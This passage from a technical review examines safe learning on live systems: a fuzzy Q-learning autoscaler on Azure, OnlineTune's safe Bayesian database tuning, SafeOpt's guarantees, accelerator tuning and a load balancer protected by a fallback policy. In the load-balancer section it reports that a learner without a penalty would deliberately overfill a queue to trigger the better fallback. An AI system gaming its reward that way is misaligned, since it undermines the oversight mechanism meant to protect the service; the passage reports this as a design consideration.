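Jamshidi and colleagues also describe an alternative for operators who are confident about what to do in some situations. To enter the rule "if the workload is high and the response time is bad, add two machines", an operator could find the table row for that situation, set the stored value for adding two machines to 0.5, and leave the other four values at zero. The learner would then start with the operator's choice in that situation but could change it later. They expect this to speed up learning, but they ran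 their experiments from an empty table, so they don't show how much it helps.

The initial value determines how much evidence the learner needs to overturn the rule. If adding two machines is worth nothing, each full-strength update lowers the value by 10%, so it takes 16 updates to bring 0.5 below 0.1. The learner makes those updates only while the service is in the situation the rule covers, so a bad rule about a rare situation could survive for weeks. If the initial value were very small, one unlucky result could overturn a good rule.

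Initial values also have no effect while the controller acts at random. Two of the exploration schedules began with a random phase (ε = 1), during which the controller ignored its table. An operator's rules can protect the service on its first day only if exploration also starts low.

Earlier work gives some support for starting from rules. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2019) reviews a method by Zhao and colleagues that prepares rules offline and then refines them on the running system. The method could take as long to reach its final rules as learning from nothing, but its rules were more effective at the start. On a live system, being effective early is arguably more important than learning faster, because users experience every step of the learning. Such knowledge can also take other forms. Operators of a cooling plant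 can set limits on what a learner may try, and a language model can offer an operator's rules of thumb second-hand.

### A day on Azure

The experiment used real Azure machines but an artificial service, which calculated Fibonacci numbers with a built-in delay. A program generated requests in six patterns, and the controller could run between one and seven machines. Each run lasted 24 hours. Jamshidi and colleagues compared five strategies:

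- a learner that began with random actions and then reduced exploration to 20%;
- a learner that began with random actions and then stopped exploring;
- a learner with constant high exploration;
- a controller that acted at random throughout;
- a fixed fuzzy controller with rules that the researchers had obtained from users, and no learning.

They also ran Azure's own autoscaler. *Fuzzy Self-Learning Controllers for Elasticity Management in Dynamic Cloud Architectures* (2016), the conference version of the paper, gives the results. Each pair in the table below is the 95th-percentile response time in milliseconds, followed by the average number of machines. The learner shown is the version that reduced exploration to 20%.

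| Workload | Learner's steps to convergence | Learner | Fixed rules | Azure's autoscaler | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big spike | 32 | 1,212 / 2.2 | 1,339 / 3.2 | 1,409 / 3.3 | 1,193 / 3.2 |
| Dual phase | 34 | 548 / 3.6 | 729 / 3.8 | 712 / 4.0 | 723 / 4.1 |
| Large variations | 40 | 991 / 4.3 | 1,233 / 5.1 | 1,341 / 5.5 | 1,594 / 4.8 |
| Quickly varying | 65 | 1,319 / 4.4 | 1,341 / 5.3 | 1,431 / 5.4 | 2,098 / 5.9 |
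| Slowly varying | 24 | 512 / 3.6 | 567 / 3.7 | 1,101 / 3.7 | 572 / 5.0 |
| Steep, three phases | 27 | 561 / 3.4 | 512 / 3.9 | 1,412 / 4.0 | 722 / 4.8 |

The learner used fewer machines than the fixed rules on all six workloads, by 14% on average, and it was faster on five. It also beat Azure's autoscaler on both measures for all six. The learner that stopped exploring took 28 to 98 steps to converge, and the one with constant exploration took 23 to 86.

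Each step took several minutes because the controller had to wait for machines to start or stop. The random controller never converged, and the table lists it at 328 steps for every workload, presumably the number of steps in a day. That would make each step 4.4 minutes long. At that rate, the learner in the table took between 1.75 and 4.75 hours to converge.

Converging in 24 steps is surprisingly fast for a table of 45 values. The firing degrees at each step add up to one, so 24 steps amount to 24 full-strength updates spread over the whole table, each moving a value only a tenth of the way to its target. Most of the values must still have been far from accurate when the learner "converged", which here means only that the rules' conclusions had almost stopped changing. The learner may have found good actions for common situations, but it can't have learned much about the rest.

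On three of the six workloads, the controller that took random actions responded faster than Azure's autoscaler. On the big spike, it also used slightly fewer machines than Azure's autoscaler and responded slightly faster than the learner. Either the workloads are a poor test or Azure's autoscaler had unsuitable settings, and both possibilities weaken the comparison with Azure. The comparison with the fixed rules is more informative because an operator might use such rules, but the table gives single figures with no range, so small differences could be due to chance.

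The figures also cover the whole day, without separating the first hours, when the learner acted mostly at random, from the later hours, when it used what it had learned. An owner who wants to know whether the first day would be acceptable needs separate figures for the two periods.

### Renting extra machines while the controller learns

Jamshidi and colleagues admit that early actions may be poor and may leave the service with too few or too many machines. They suggest temporary over-provisioning but did not test it. Another strategy would keep extra machines running until the learner has found a good policy and can take over.

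Keeping all seven machines running for four and three-quarter hours, the longest that the learner in the table took, would use about 13 more machine-hours than the fixed rules, which used 4.2 machines on average. The learner later saves about 14 machine-hours a day compared with the fixed rules, so it would make up the difference within a day.

With seven machines running, however, responses would nearly always be good, so the six of the nine rules that cover OK or bad responses would rarely fire, and their values would stay near zero. In the other three situations, an extra machine would add cost without making responses faster, so the learner would learn to remove machines. When the owner withdrew the surplus, the service would depend on a controller that favours removing machines and has had little training on shortages.

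A smaller surplus would protect the service less but let the learner learn more. The owner could start with one or two spare machines, enter the operators' rules for the six situations with slower responses, and withdraw the spares one at a time. The spares would have to be running already, because a machine that takes nine minutes to start is little help in a sudden shortage. None of this would work for a kiln or a cooling plant, because the owner can't rent a second one for a short time.

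### How operators' rules fail

If operators' rules were always good, a learner would have little to add. Jamshidi and colleagues list five ways in which they fall short:

- **Missing.** The operator has no rule to offer, perhaps because the service is new.
- **Partial.** The operator knows what to do in some situations but not in others.
- **Suboptimal.** The rules work but waste machines, or several of them do the same job.
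- **Uneven.** Some rules are precise and others are little more than guesses.
- **Outdated.** The rules were right at first, but the software or the demand has since changed.

FQL4KE can fill gaps and replace poor conclusions, so it addresses the first three fairly directly. An operator could express the fourth by giving guesses lower initial values. Outdated rules are harder to handle, because the learner can detect a change only if it keeps trying alternatives. On the quickly varying workload, the learner that kept exploring 20% of the time used 4.4 machines and the one that stopped used 4.8, at about the same response time. Exploring at that rate means choosing any given rule's conclusion at random in about 66 steps a day, for as long as the service runs. A more cautious owner could leave exploration off and turn it back on after each software release.

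The learner also changes only the "then" half of a rule. The operator still sets the boundaries between categories, such as "medium" and "high" workload, and Jamshidi and colleagues leave learning those boundaries to future work. If the operator sets the threshold for "bad" response times too high, changing that rule's action can't make the controller react earlier.

Operators can check what the controller has learned before trusting it, because the best-valued action in each row gives a rule in plain words, nine in all. An operator who found the rule "if the workload is high and the response time is bad, remove two machines", for example, would know that something had gone wrong.

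### Using the system's structure to choose what to try

Random exploration is slow but feasible with five actions per situation, but other systems have hundreds or thousands of possible settings. Metzger and colleagues looked for a better order to try them in, using a feature model, a tree that shows which parts of a program an operator can switch on and how they depend on one another. In their example, a web application logs a small, medium or large amount of data and can offer search, recommendations or both. Recommendations need at least medium logging, so the feature model rules out combining them with small logging in advance.

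Their method picks one feature, tries the combinations that contain it, and moves on to related features on the same branch. It prioritizes features that appear in many valid combinations. They tested it on two versions of a database, a compiler and a cloud management system, each with 344 to 2,560 combinations. The task was to find a combination that reached a given performance target.

Random search tried about half of the combinations on average. For the database version with the deepest tree, the guided search tried 42%, which is 18.8% fewer than random search. For the compiler, whose features form a flat list, it tried almost as many as random search. The average reduction was 7.2%, which is modest given the work of drawing up a feature model.

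Knowing what had changed after a software update helped far more. Metzger and colleagues had the search try newly available combinations first and postpone features that had appeared only in failed combinations. Across a series of updates, this reduced the number of trials by 64.6% on average. The method worked almost equally well when the search was otherwise random, so the benefit came from using past results and trying what was new first. After one update to the cloud management system, however, the search took longer and the system used 7.9% more energy than with plain random search.

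*Feature model-guided online reinforcement learning for self-adaptive services* (Quinton and Baresi, 2020) later built the same ideas into reinforcement learners. On a cloud management service, learning was 58.8% faster with many possible actions and 61.3% faster after updates. Service quality improved less, by 7.8% and 23.7% respectively.

Even a shorter search can be too long for a live service. In the cloud management test, each combination had an hour to show its effect, and learning after an update took 180 trials, or seven and a half days. A feature model also defines which combinations are possible but doesn't identify the harmful ones. An operator's rule such as "never turn on every optional feature at peak time" would supply some of that missing information.

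### The same autoscaler against a better comparator

Researchers have published learned autoscalers for more than a decade, but few companies use them. A common explanation is that learned controllers break down under live conditions, where readings arrive late and demand changes abruptly. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) tested this explanation on three influential systems. DeepRM allocates computing resources to jobs, and Decima schedules the stages of large data-processing jobs. The third system, an autoscaler by Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, resembles FQL4KE in that it also keeps a table of values and learns while it runs.

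Khilji and colleagues simulated each of the three systems under three kinds of disturbance: delayed readings, a heavy-tailed workload in which a few jobs were far larger than the rest, and small changes to the learned controller's readings that were chosen to mislead it. For each of the nine combinations, they predicted that the learned controller would do worse than its comparator. They recorded every prediction before the disturbed runs, along with the comparator, the measure, the size of the disturbance and the statistical test, so that they could not choose a convenient comparison afterwards. Each test used 30 pairs of runs, in which both controllers faced the same workload.

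Seven of the nine predictions failed, which at face value suggests that learned controllers work well under live conditions. The largest apparent success was with Rossi's autoscaler when readings arrived ten seconds late. The learned controller's cost was 965 units lower than its comparator's in that case.

The baseline in that test was a simple threshold rule that came with the simulator. Such a rule works very badly when readings arrive late. It adds a copy of the service when a reading shows an overload, then adds another when the next outdated reading shows the same overload. By the time the readings catch up, the service has far too many copies, and the rule starts removing them just as fast. In the simulation, the number of copies swung between the minimum and the maximum, and the load repeatedly reached about three times what the service could handle.

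Khilji and colleagues then replaced the threshold rule with an equivalent of the autoscaler in Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running services on clusters of computers. It compares the measured load with a target of 50% and changes the number of copies in proportion, so that four copies at 75% become six. It ignores deviations of up to 10%, and it removes copies only after a five-minute stabilisation period. These two precautions stop it from swinging. In the table, a positive number means that the learned autoscaler had the lower cost:

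| Condition | Against the threshold rule | Against the Kubernetes equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Readings ten seconds late | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavy-tailed workload | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Misleading readings | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The learned controller's advantage under delay fell from 965 units to 23, and the Kubernetes equivalent did better under the other three conditions. Changing the Kubernetes equivalent's settings made little difference. Across eight combinations of target load and stabilisation period, the learned controller's advantage under delay never exceeded 62 units, and with a target load of 60% or more, the Kubernetes equivalent did better under delay as well.

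The table contains some evidence that the learned controller coped better with delay. Its cost was 31.6 units higher than the Kubernetes equivalent's with no disturbance but 23 units lower with late readings, so the delay raised the Kubernetes equivalent's cost by about 55 units more than the learned controller's. That is a small fraction of the difference the original comparison suggested. In most conditions, the learned controller's cost was also too high to begin with for this advantage to matter.

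The learned autoscaler also changed the configuration too often. With no disturbance, it made about 1,500 changes in each test period, against 56 for the threshold rule. An operator would notice that immediately, because each change can disrupt requests and fill the logs. But it barely affected the cost score, which gave changes a weight of only 1%, compared with 90% for breaches of the service's performance target and 9% for resources. Raising the weight of changes to 30% made the threshold rule's lead about five times as large. FQL4KE's reward contains no term for changes, and on Azure the learner in the table above made 22% more of them than Azure's own autoscaler.

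The comparison also depended on whether the controller was still learning. When Khilji and colleagues froze the learned autoscaler at a checkpoint, its cost with no disturbance rose from 204 to 609. Under delay, the frozen version's cost was 234 units higher than the threshold rule's, while the cost of the version that kept learning was 965 units lower. This controller evidently depended on continued learning, although a poor checkpoint could explain part of the gap.

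The other two systems gave mixed evidence. Under delay, DeepRM's comparator did nothing in 69% of steps because of how the test handled outdated actions. Handling them differently reduced DeepRM's lead by 63%. Decima did better, beating a stronger scheduler under every condition, although at one smaller delay it lost to its original comparator in 24 of 30 runs. Its published advantage on a real cluster was 21%, but the released software did not include the comparators from that experiment. Against the best comparator in the released software, Decima's advantage was 3%.

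Khilji and colleagues conclude that the existing comparisons can't settle whether learned controllers withstand live conditions. That seems right, but their results don't show that learning is useless for running services either, since Decima beat both schedulers they tried in most conditions. They tested only three systems, two of which have authors in common, and their simulators leave out much of what goes wrong in practice, such as programs competing for the same hardware. The results do show convincingly that a large margin over a weak comparator is almost no guide to the margin over a good one.

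They did not test FQL4KE, but its results have a similar weakness. Jamshidi and colleagues report a single set of results for Azure's autoscaler, and random actions sometimes did better than it. Their fixed rules are a fairer comparison, but they admit that less sensible rules would have lost to Azure's autoscaler, so the learner's lead over fixed rules also depends on who wrote the rules. Someone repeating the experiment today should first tune the ordinary autoscaler for each workload, which may achieve much of the gain without risk to users. They should then start the learner from the best rules the operators can write, keep exploration low, and report the first few hours separately.

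## A live database tuned without falling below its defaults

An autoscaler's owner can rent spare machines to absorb its mistakes, but a bad setting on a database server slows every query at once. A database server such as MySQL has hundreds of settings, called knobs, which control things like how much memory it uses for recently read data and how many threads can run at the same time. OnlineTune, which researchers at Peking University and Alibaba published in 2022, adjusts the knobs of a running database and tries to always keep performance above the baseline set by the default settings.

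### Tuning a clone

Most automatic tuners work on a copy of the database. They replay recorded queries on it, measure the speed, change the settings and repeat. *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OnlineTune, reports that this search takes hours or days, and that the owner must pay for a second server, run it inside their private network to protect the data, and prepare a new snapshot for every round of tuning.

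The live database may change before the search ends. Under TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates order processing, the data almost tripled in 33 hours. Zhang and colleagues took the best settings that two tuners had found for a fixed workload and applied them while the mix of transactions gradually changed. The settings beat the default at first, but after 75 minutes they were worse.

Many owners have no suitable clone anyway. Bohan Zhang, in *Lessons Learned from Automatically Optimizing Databases Using Machine Learning*, describes what happened at OtterTune, a tuning company he cofounded. Customers' test databases ran on smaller machines with only part of the data. Customers also couldn't record a workload to replay, because the built-in logs didn't show where transactions began and ended, and writing every query to disk added too much overhead. Most customers let OtterTune carefully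 tune their production databases, as long as the customers controlled what changed and when.

A tuner designed to run on a clone of a database is dangerous on a live one. Zhang and colleagues tested OtterTune's method, which fits a statistical model, and CDBTune, which uses reinforcement learning, on a MySQL instance running the TPC-C benchmark. Between 50% and 70% of the suggested settings performed worse than the default, and two of the settings hung the system by allocating more memory than the machine had. At one trial every three minutes, a live database would spend 12 to 17 hours of its first day below its default performance. The tuners' designers had no reason to prevent such trials, because on a clone they do no harm and help the tuner learn which settings to avoid.

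### Predicting the effect of an untried setting

To avoid bad trials, a tuner has to predict how an untried setting will perform and how far off that prediction could be. A Gaussian process does both. It assumes that performance varies smoothly with the settings, and it uses a formula called a kernel to specify how strongly the results of any two settings are correlated. The correlation is close to 1 for similar settings and falls towards 0 as the settings get further apart.

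Suppose that before any trials the tuner expects every setting to handle about 1,000 transactions a second, with a standard deviation of 100. It then measures setting A at 1,100, with negligible noise. For another setting whose correlation with A is ρ, the prediction becomes

mean = 1,000 + 100ρ, standard deviation = 100 × √(1 − ρ²).

A nearby setting with ρ = 0.95 has a predicted mean of 1,095 and a standard deviation of 31, while a more distant one with ρ = 0.5 has a mean of 1,050 and a standard deviation of 87. With many measurements the calculation needs matrices, but the standard deviation is still small near the measured settings and large elsewhere.

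Bayesian optimisation uses a model like this to choose each trial. The ordinary version favours settings with a high predicted mean or high uncertainty, since either might be the best. This leads it to try regions where the model is uncertain, including the extreme ends of each knob's range.

### Growing a safe set

Safe Bayesian optimisation adds a check before the tuner tries a setting. The tuner calculates a lower confidence bound, the predicted mean minus β standard deviations, and tries the setting only if this bound is above a threshold.

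If the threshold is the default's 1,000 transactions a second and β is 2, a setting with a predicted mean of 1,050 and a standard deviation of 30 has a lower bound of 990, so the tuner rejects it. A second setting with a mean of 1,030 and a standard deviation of 10 has a lower bound of 1,010, so the tuner accepts it even though its predicted mean is lower. If the two settings are neighbours, trying the second also gives information about the first. If the first setting's standard deviation then falls to 20 while its mean stays at 1,050, its lower bound rises to 1,010 and the tuner may try it too. The safe set starts with only the default and grows outward in this way.

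Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. Their main version extends the safe set by using a limit on how steeply performance can change. If a safe setting has a lower bound of 1,040 and performance can't change by more than 4 transactions a second per megabyte, every setting within 10 megabytes of it must reach at least 1,000. They also describe the version in the example above, which applies the lower bound directly to each new setting. SafeOpt works as follows:

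1. Start with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all measurements so far and work out the safe set.
3. Within that set, mark the settings that could still turn out to be the best.
4. Also mark the settings that could prove new ones safe if they perform well.
5. Try the marked setting with the widest confidence interval, then return to step 2.

Step 4 sometimes makes SafeOpt try a mediocre setting just above the threshold, because a good result there would let it classify more settings as safe. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tried the safe setting with the highest upper bound. In some simulations, the simpler method skipped these mediocre settings and got stuck at a local optimum.

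They prove that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, SafeOpt never tries a setting below the threshold and eventually gets as close as the user likes to the best setting it can reach safely. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The performance curve is smooth, and the user knows a limit on its slope and another on its overall roughness.
- Measurement noise averages out to zero and stays within a known bound.
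- The starting settings really are safe.
- The curve doesn't change over time, and a trial has no effect on later ones.

As the two boilers showed, every method needs some assumptions. A live database violates the last assumption because its workload changes and its data grow.

### Two standard deviations are too few

The proof also requires a much wider confidence interval than the example used. For 100 trials and a 1% chance of failure, SafeOpt's formula gives an interval of more than 480 standard deviations on each side of the mean, even if the formula's measure of how much the trials can reveal is only 1. With that interval, the setting with a mean of 1,030 and a standard deviation of 10 would have a lower bound far below zero, so the tuner would never leave the default.

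Programmers have therefore used 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations instead, which invalidates the proof. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested whether this matters in practice. They generated an artificial curve that satisfied SafeOpt's assumptions and ran the algorithm on it 10,000 times. With two standard deviations, 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. With a newer formula, which is still valid but much less conservative, none did. The test was harsh because the threshold was only slightly below the curve's average, which made a large part of the range unsafe. The MySQL trials suggest that conditions in a database can be just as harsh.

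The newer formula still needs the limit on the curve's roughness, or norm. When Fiedler and colleagues set the limit to 2.5 for a curve whose norm was actually 10, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. Setting the limit very high as a precaution widens the intervals, and the search can get stuck at its starting point. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive the limit from ordinary engineering knowledge.

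Their alternative, LoSBO, tests safety using limits on the noise and the slope instead of the Gaussian process. If the noise is at most 20 and the slope is at most 4 per megabyte, then after a trial measures 1,060, any setting within 10 megabytes must reach at least 1,000. The Gaussian process only decides which safe setting to try next, so errors in it can waste time but can't cause harm. An engineer may well know a slope limit for a motor or a valve, but it's hard to see where one would come from for a database knob.

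A later paper, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), estimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Users no longer have to guess the norm, but the curve must still belong to the family that the kernel describes.

### How OnlineTune works

OnlineTune adapts the safe set to a database with 40 knobs and a changing workload. It makes one decision every three minutes.

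OnlineTune first describes the current conditions, or context, in numbers, including the rate at which queries arrive and a neural network's summary of their text. The database's query planner also provides estimates of how many rows the queries will examine, what share of those rows they will filter out, and whether they use an index. The Gaussian process predicts performance from the context and the settings together, so a trial under one workload also provides evidence about similar workloads.

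The model adds a term for the context to a term for the settings, so a change in workload can raise or lower the whole performance curve but can't change which setting is best. OnlineTune can prefer different settings for different workloads only because it also groups past observations by similar context and fits a separate model to each group. Zhang and colleagues introduced the grouping largely to save computing time, but when they removed it, performance fell on both workloads they tested.

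**The search region.** SafeOpt has to check a finite list of settings, and 40 knobs with only three values each would give 12 quintillion combinations. OnlineTune therefore searches a small box around the best setting found so far. The box might initially extend 5% of each knob's range in either direction. It doubles in size after a run of improvements and halves after a run of failures. When searching the box stops yielding improvements, OnlineTune searches along a straight line through the best setting, in a random direction or along one important knob. A small region also makes the predictions more reliable, because every candidate is close to settings the tuner has already tried.

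A setting that passes the confidence test must also follow the rules in MysqlTuner, a program based on database administrators' rules of thumb. One rule is that the memory buffers together must fit into the machine's memory. Another is that the buffer for joining tables should be larger if the database makes more than 250 joins a day without an index.

Some rules are wrong for a particular database, so OnlineTune counts how often each rule blocks a setting that the model recommends. When the count reaches a limit, OnlineTune ignores the rule and tries the setting. If enough of these trials are safe, it relaxes the rule, for example by widening the permitted range. The operator can set a higher limit for a more trustworthy rule, much as a larger initial value in FQL4KE's table makes an autoscaling rule harder to overturn. The operator would be wise to exempt the memory rule from these trials,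 since breaking it once could hang the database.

### Twenty hours of changing queries

Zhang and colleagues tested OnlineTune on a cloud server with eight virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. They chose 40 knobs that MySQL can change without a restart. The safety threshold was the performance of settings chosen by experienced administrators, a much higher standard than MySQL's factory settings. The administrators gave the main data buffer 13 gigabytes, compared with 128 megabytes in the factory settings.

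The main test used three workloads: TPC-C, JOB (a set of complex analytical queries) and a benchmark based on Twitter. The mix of queries kept changing over 400 three-minute intervals, or 20 hours. Zhang and colleagues compared OnlineTune with the administrators' settings, MysqlTuner alone and four tuners designed to run on clones: ordinary Bayesian optimisation in the style of OtterTune; the reinforcement learner from CDBTune; QTune, which also takes account of the queries; and ResTune, which accepts constraints but learns about them partly by breaking them.

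Between 22.2% and 97.8% of the settings suggested by the four clone-based tuners were unsafe, meaning worse than the administrators' settings. OnlineTune made 91.0% to 99.5% fewer unsafe suggestions, which works out to at most about 35 unsafe intervals out of 400. It never caused a system failure, while the others caused several. Overall, it performed 16.2% to 21.9% better than the administrators' settings and 10.1% to 19.7% better than MysqlTuner.

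OnlineTune had more difficulty with abrupt workload changes. In another test, the workload switched between TPC-C and JOB every 100 intervals. After the first switch, OnlineTune tried several settings that were slightly too slow before it found good ones. It did better when the same workload returned, because it could reuse the earlier model.

The price of caution shows up most clearly with fixed workloads, for which the other tuners were designed. Each cell below gives the largest improvement found, followed by the number of trials needed to get within 10% of the estimated optimum:

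| Workload | OnlineTune | Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | ResTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-C | 17.0% / 176 | 20.0% / 74 | 12.0% / not reached |
| Twitter | 48.2% / 129 | 43.4% / 158 | 47.0% / 10 |
| JOB | 11.7% / 141 | 7.8% / not reached | 11.8% / 155 |

On TPC-C, with three-minute trials, OnlineTune took almost nine hours, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation took less than four. OnlineTune was faster on the other two workloads, probably because a small region around a good starting point is also a sensible place to search.

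OnlineTune needs no clone of the database, but these tests all ran on the researchers' own server, using benchmarks and one real workload, rather than on a customer's production database. The real workload came from a database monitoring service and covered six hours of one day in September 2021. On that workload, OnlineTune performed 39.4% better than the administrators' settings, and its few unsafe choices near the start performed within 10% of the default.

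Bohan Zhang reports some evidence from real customers that casts doubt on the need for continuous tuning. He says that automated tuning works better in the real world than in the laboratory, but that many users got most of the benefit during a free first month and then left. He wrote on one slide, "Dynamic workloads cannot save us." If those users are typical, one good fixed setting provides most of the gain, and OnlineTune's tests, where the queries were designed to keep changing, exaggerate the value of adjusting it every three minutes.

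### Cliffs in the performance curve

Some knobs violate the smoothness assumption. MySQL's thread_concurrency limits how many threads may work inside its storage engine, but the default value of 0 means no limit. A Gaussian process predicts that 1 will perform almost as well as 0 because the values are so close, but 1 restricts the engine to a single thread. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the experts' rules, knobs of this kind caused most of the unsafe suggestions. OnlineTune normally avoids the problem with a rule that rejects limits below half the number of processors.

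Removing the confidence test, though, increased the number of unsafe suggestions much more than removing the rules did. The rules cover a few specific dangers, and the model handles the many other combinations that have no rule.

*CATune* (2026) tries to obtain more rules automatically by looking for ordering constraints, such as a requirement that one setting must not exceed another. In one test that ignored such a constraint, 9 of 200 trial settings prevented the database from starting, and all nine violated the constraint. With correct constraints, CATune's final performance was 59% better than the baseline's. After the researchers added two false constraints of the kind a language model might invent, it was 32% worse than the baseline's. OnlineTune's way of relaxing rules could help, since a false constraint would eventually block a setting that OnlineTune's model predicts to be safe.

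Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough*, look for rules in the database's source code. Their system, SysInsight, shares its lead author with OnlineTune. It traces which functions a knob controls and has a language model propose how to adjust the knob when one of those functions takes too much time. Experiments then turn the proposal into a rule with a specific condition and step size, and the system updates its confidence in each rule as results come in. SysInsight reached its best settings an average of 7.11 times faster than the strongest competing method, and those settings performed 19.9% better. Reading the code could also reveal that a thread setting of 0 means "no limit", which trials at 8, 16 and 32 threads would not show.

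### When the default moves

OnlineTune's threshold is the performance the default settings would achieve under the current workload, which can't be observed while the database runs on other settings. If the defaults would handle 1,000 transactions a second in the morning and 1,060 in the evening, settings that deliver a steady 1,030 are safe in the morning but unsafe in the evening, even though their measured throughput hasn't changed.

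Zhang and colleagues assume that the tuner can find the default's performance for any workload, for example from a model trained on past records. The safety test uses this figure as if it were exact. Suppose instead that the estimate of 1,000 has a standard deviation of 25. The setting with a mean of 1,030 and a standard deviation of 10 is still 30 ahead, but if the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of √(10² + 25²), or about 27. Subtracting twice that from 30 gives −24, so the tuner should reject the setting it previously accepted.

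The owner could improve the estimate by occasionally returning to the default for one interval. Doing this for one interval in 20 would give 24 fresh measurements a day and give up about 5% of any gain from the tuner. The owner could also use these measurements to check directly whether the tuner is worth having, which OtterTune's customers found hard to judge on a changing workload.

### Good settings beyond the safe set

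SafeOpt is guaranteed to find only the best setting it can reach without passing through unsafe ones. Suppose throughput is 1,000 at the default buffer size, falls to 900 as the buffer grows, and rises to 1,300 at much larger sizes. A safe tuner will stop at the edge of the dip, however many trials it runs.

With 40 knobs, there may be a way around such a dip by changing another knob first. In one test, OnlineTune started from MySQL's factory settings, and after about 150 trials it performed about as well as when it started from the administrators' settings. This is encouraging, but the threshold in that test was also lower, because it was set at the performance of the factory settings, so any dip was easier to cross.

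Even a slightly inaccurate clone would be useful here. The owner could use it to try the large buffers without risk and find a second starting point, then test that point on the live database at a quiet hour. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining tuning on a clone with tuning on the live database in future work. An administrator who has seen large buffers work elsewhere could also suggest the second starting point.

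### Particle accelerators

In a particle accelerator, the hardware sets the limits, because particles that stray from the beam can damage equipment. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, the SwissFEL X-ray laser and the proton accelerator HIPA. On HIPA, a protection system stops the beam if any monitor exceeds its limit. The largest experiment adjusted 16 magnets subject to 224 limits. The algorithm searched along lines, as OnlineTune also does, and the recommended version moved by at most 10% of a magnet's range at a time. It completed two runs at full intensity without an interruption. Another safe version did trigger the protection system, in a set-up that combined all 224 limits into one and left no margin. Kirschner and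 colleagues think this set-up made the algorithm overconfident. They observed no beam losses on SwissFEL, so that experiment barely tested safety. Accelerator operators have two advantages over a database owner: their limits stay fixed while the algorithm learns, and an independent system intervenes if the algorithm chooses an unsafe setting.

### Changes that need a restart

OnlineTune avoids some of the most dangerous changes by not tuning any knob that requires a restart. *AgenticDB* (2026) notes that an incompatible value for one of these knobs can prevent the database from restarting, and that earlier tuners do little to validate settings or recover from failures. A confidence bound on throughput doesn't help when the database won't start. After an ordinary bad result, OnlineTune becomes more cautious and returns to settings near the best it has found, but by then the bad setting has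 been in use for three minutes.

Restarts also break the assumption that one trial has no effect on the next. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* and use Gaussian processes to predict how a system's state will change. Their algorithm draws many possible versions of the system from the model and accepts a policy only if it satisfies the safety limit in all of them. They tested it in simulation and on robots. It requires a known limit on roughness and at least one policy that is safe from the start. Its guarantee covers the expected harm over an episode, so a single episode can still exceed the safety limit.

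## Learning on a live server behind a fallback policy

OnlineTune tries to predict the effect of a setting before using it. A learner can also explore without such predictions if a simple, trusted policy takes over whenever the system starts to go wrong. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) compares this to training wheels on a bicycle, which let the rider wobble but not fall over.

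### A queue with and without a rescue

Suppose requests reach a server at 90 a second and the server can handle 100. The learner tries an action that cuts the server's capacity to 80, so the backlog grows by 10 requests a second. A fallback that takes over when 100 requests are waiting does so after 10 seconds, restores full capacity and clears the queue in another 10. Without a fallback, a minute of the bad action leaves 600 requests waiting, and the queue takes another minute to clear after the learner stops using that action.

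With the fallback, the backlog averages 50 requests over 20 seconds, or 1,000 request-seconds of waiting. Without it, the backlog averages 300 requests over 120 seconds, or 36,000 request-seconds. The mistake causes 36 times as much waiting without the fallback because the backlog is six times as large on average and lasts six times as long.

### Training wheels for a load balancer

Mao and colleagues applied the idea to a load balancer, a program that sends each request to one of several servers holding the same data. Their learner chooses a server and a timeout. If the server hasn't answered within the timeout, the load balancer sends a copy of the request to another server. Short timeouts speed up responses when the servers are lightly loaded, but under heavy load the extra copies can overwhelm the servers.

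A monitor checks the length of every server's queue. The danger is that requests will arrive faster than the servers can process them. This is hard to measure directly, so the monitor treats a queue of 100 requests as a warning and switches control to the fallback policy. The fallback sends each new request to the server with the shortest queue and makes no copies. The learner regains control only when every queue is empty.

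The learner normally loses one point per unit of time for each unfinished request. While the fallback is active, it loses another 500 points per unit of time, equivalent to having 500 more unfinished requests. Mao and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the learner would overfill a queue to trigger the fallback, which performs better than the random policy the learner starts with.

Rescues also control how much the learner explores. If the fallback has been inactive for 500,000 actions and then takes over repeatedly, the workload has probably changed. The program responds by making the learner's choices more random, then gradually reduces the randomness again.

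Mao and colleagues prove that restricting the learner to safe states doesn't change the best policy, as long as that policy never enters an unsafe state. The proof uses an infinite penalty instead of 500. The result may also not apply to their load balancer, since a few very large requests could push a queue past 100 even under the best policy.

### What the load balancer experiments found

The experiments used ten simulated servers of different speeds. Mao and colleagues changed the workload three times without warning: they increased the share of small requests, doubled the arrival rate and shuffled the servers' speeds. Each time, the learner's old policy pushed a queue past 100 and the fallback took over. The longest queue stayed below 300, and response times stayed under 100 milliseconds while the learner adapted.

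In a separate test, a learner without the fallback lost control within the first 1% of the run, and its queues grew without limit. The protected learner triggered the fallback regularly during this period, but its response times rarely exceeded 100 milliseconds.

After adapting, the learner responded 9.8% faster than the best fixed rule on the first workload and 11.5% faster on the third. The fixed rules used only the shortest and longest of the learner's seven timeouts (5 and 50 milliseconds), so a fixed rule with a timeout in between might have narrowed the gap.

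The paper also claims that the learner never performs worse than the fallback, which is too strong. In the queue example, the fallback alone would have caused no backlog. One rescue an hour would add about 3 milliseconds to the average response time, but one a minute would add about 185. The owner should therefore count rescues as well as check that each one succeeds.

### The Simplex architecture

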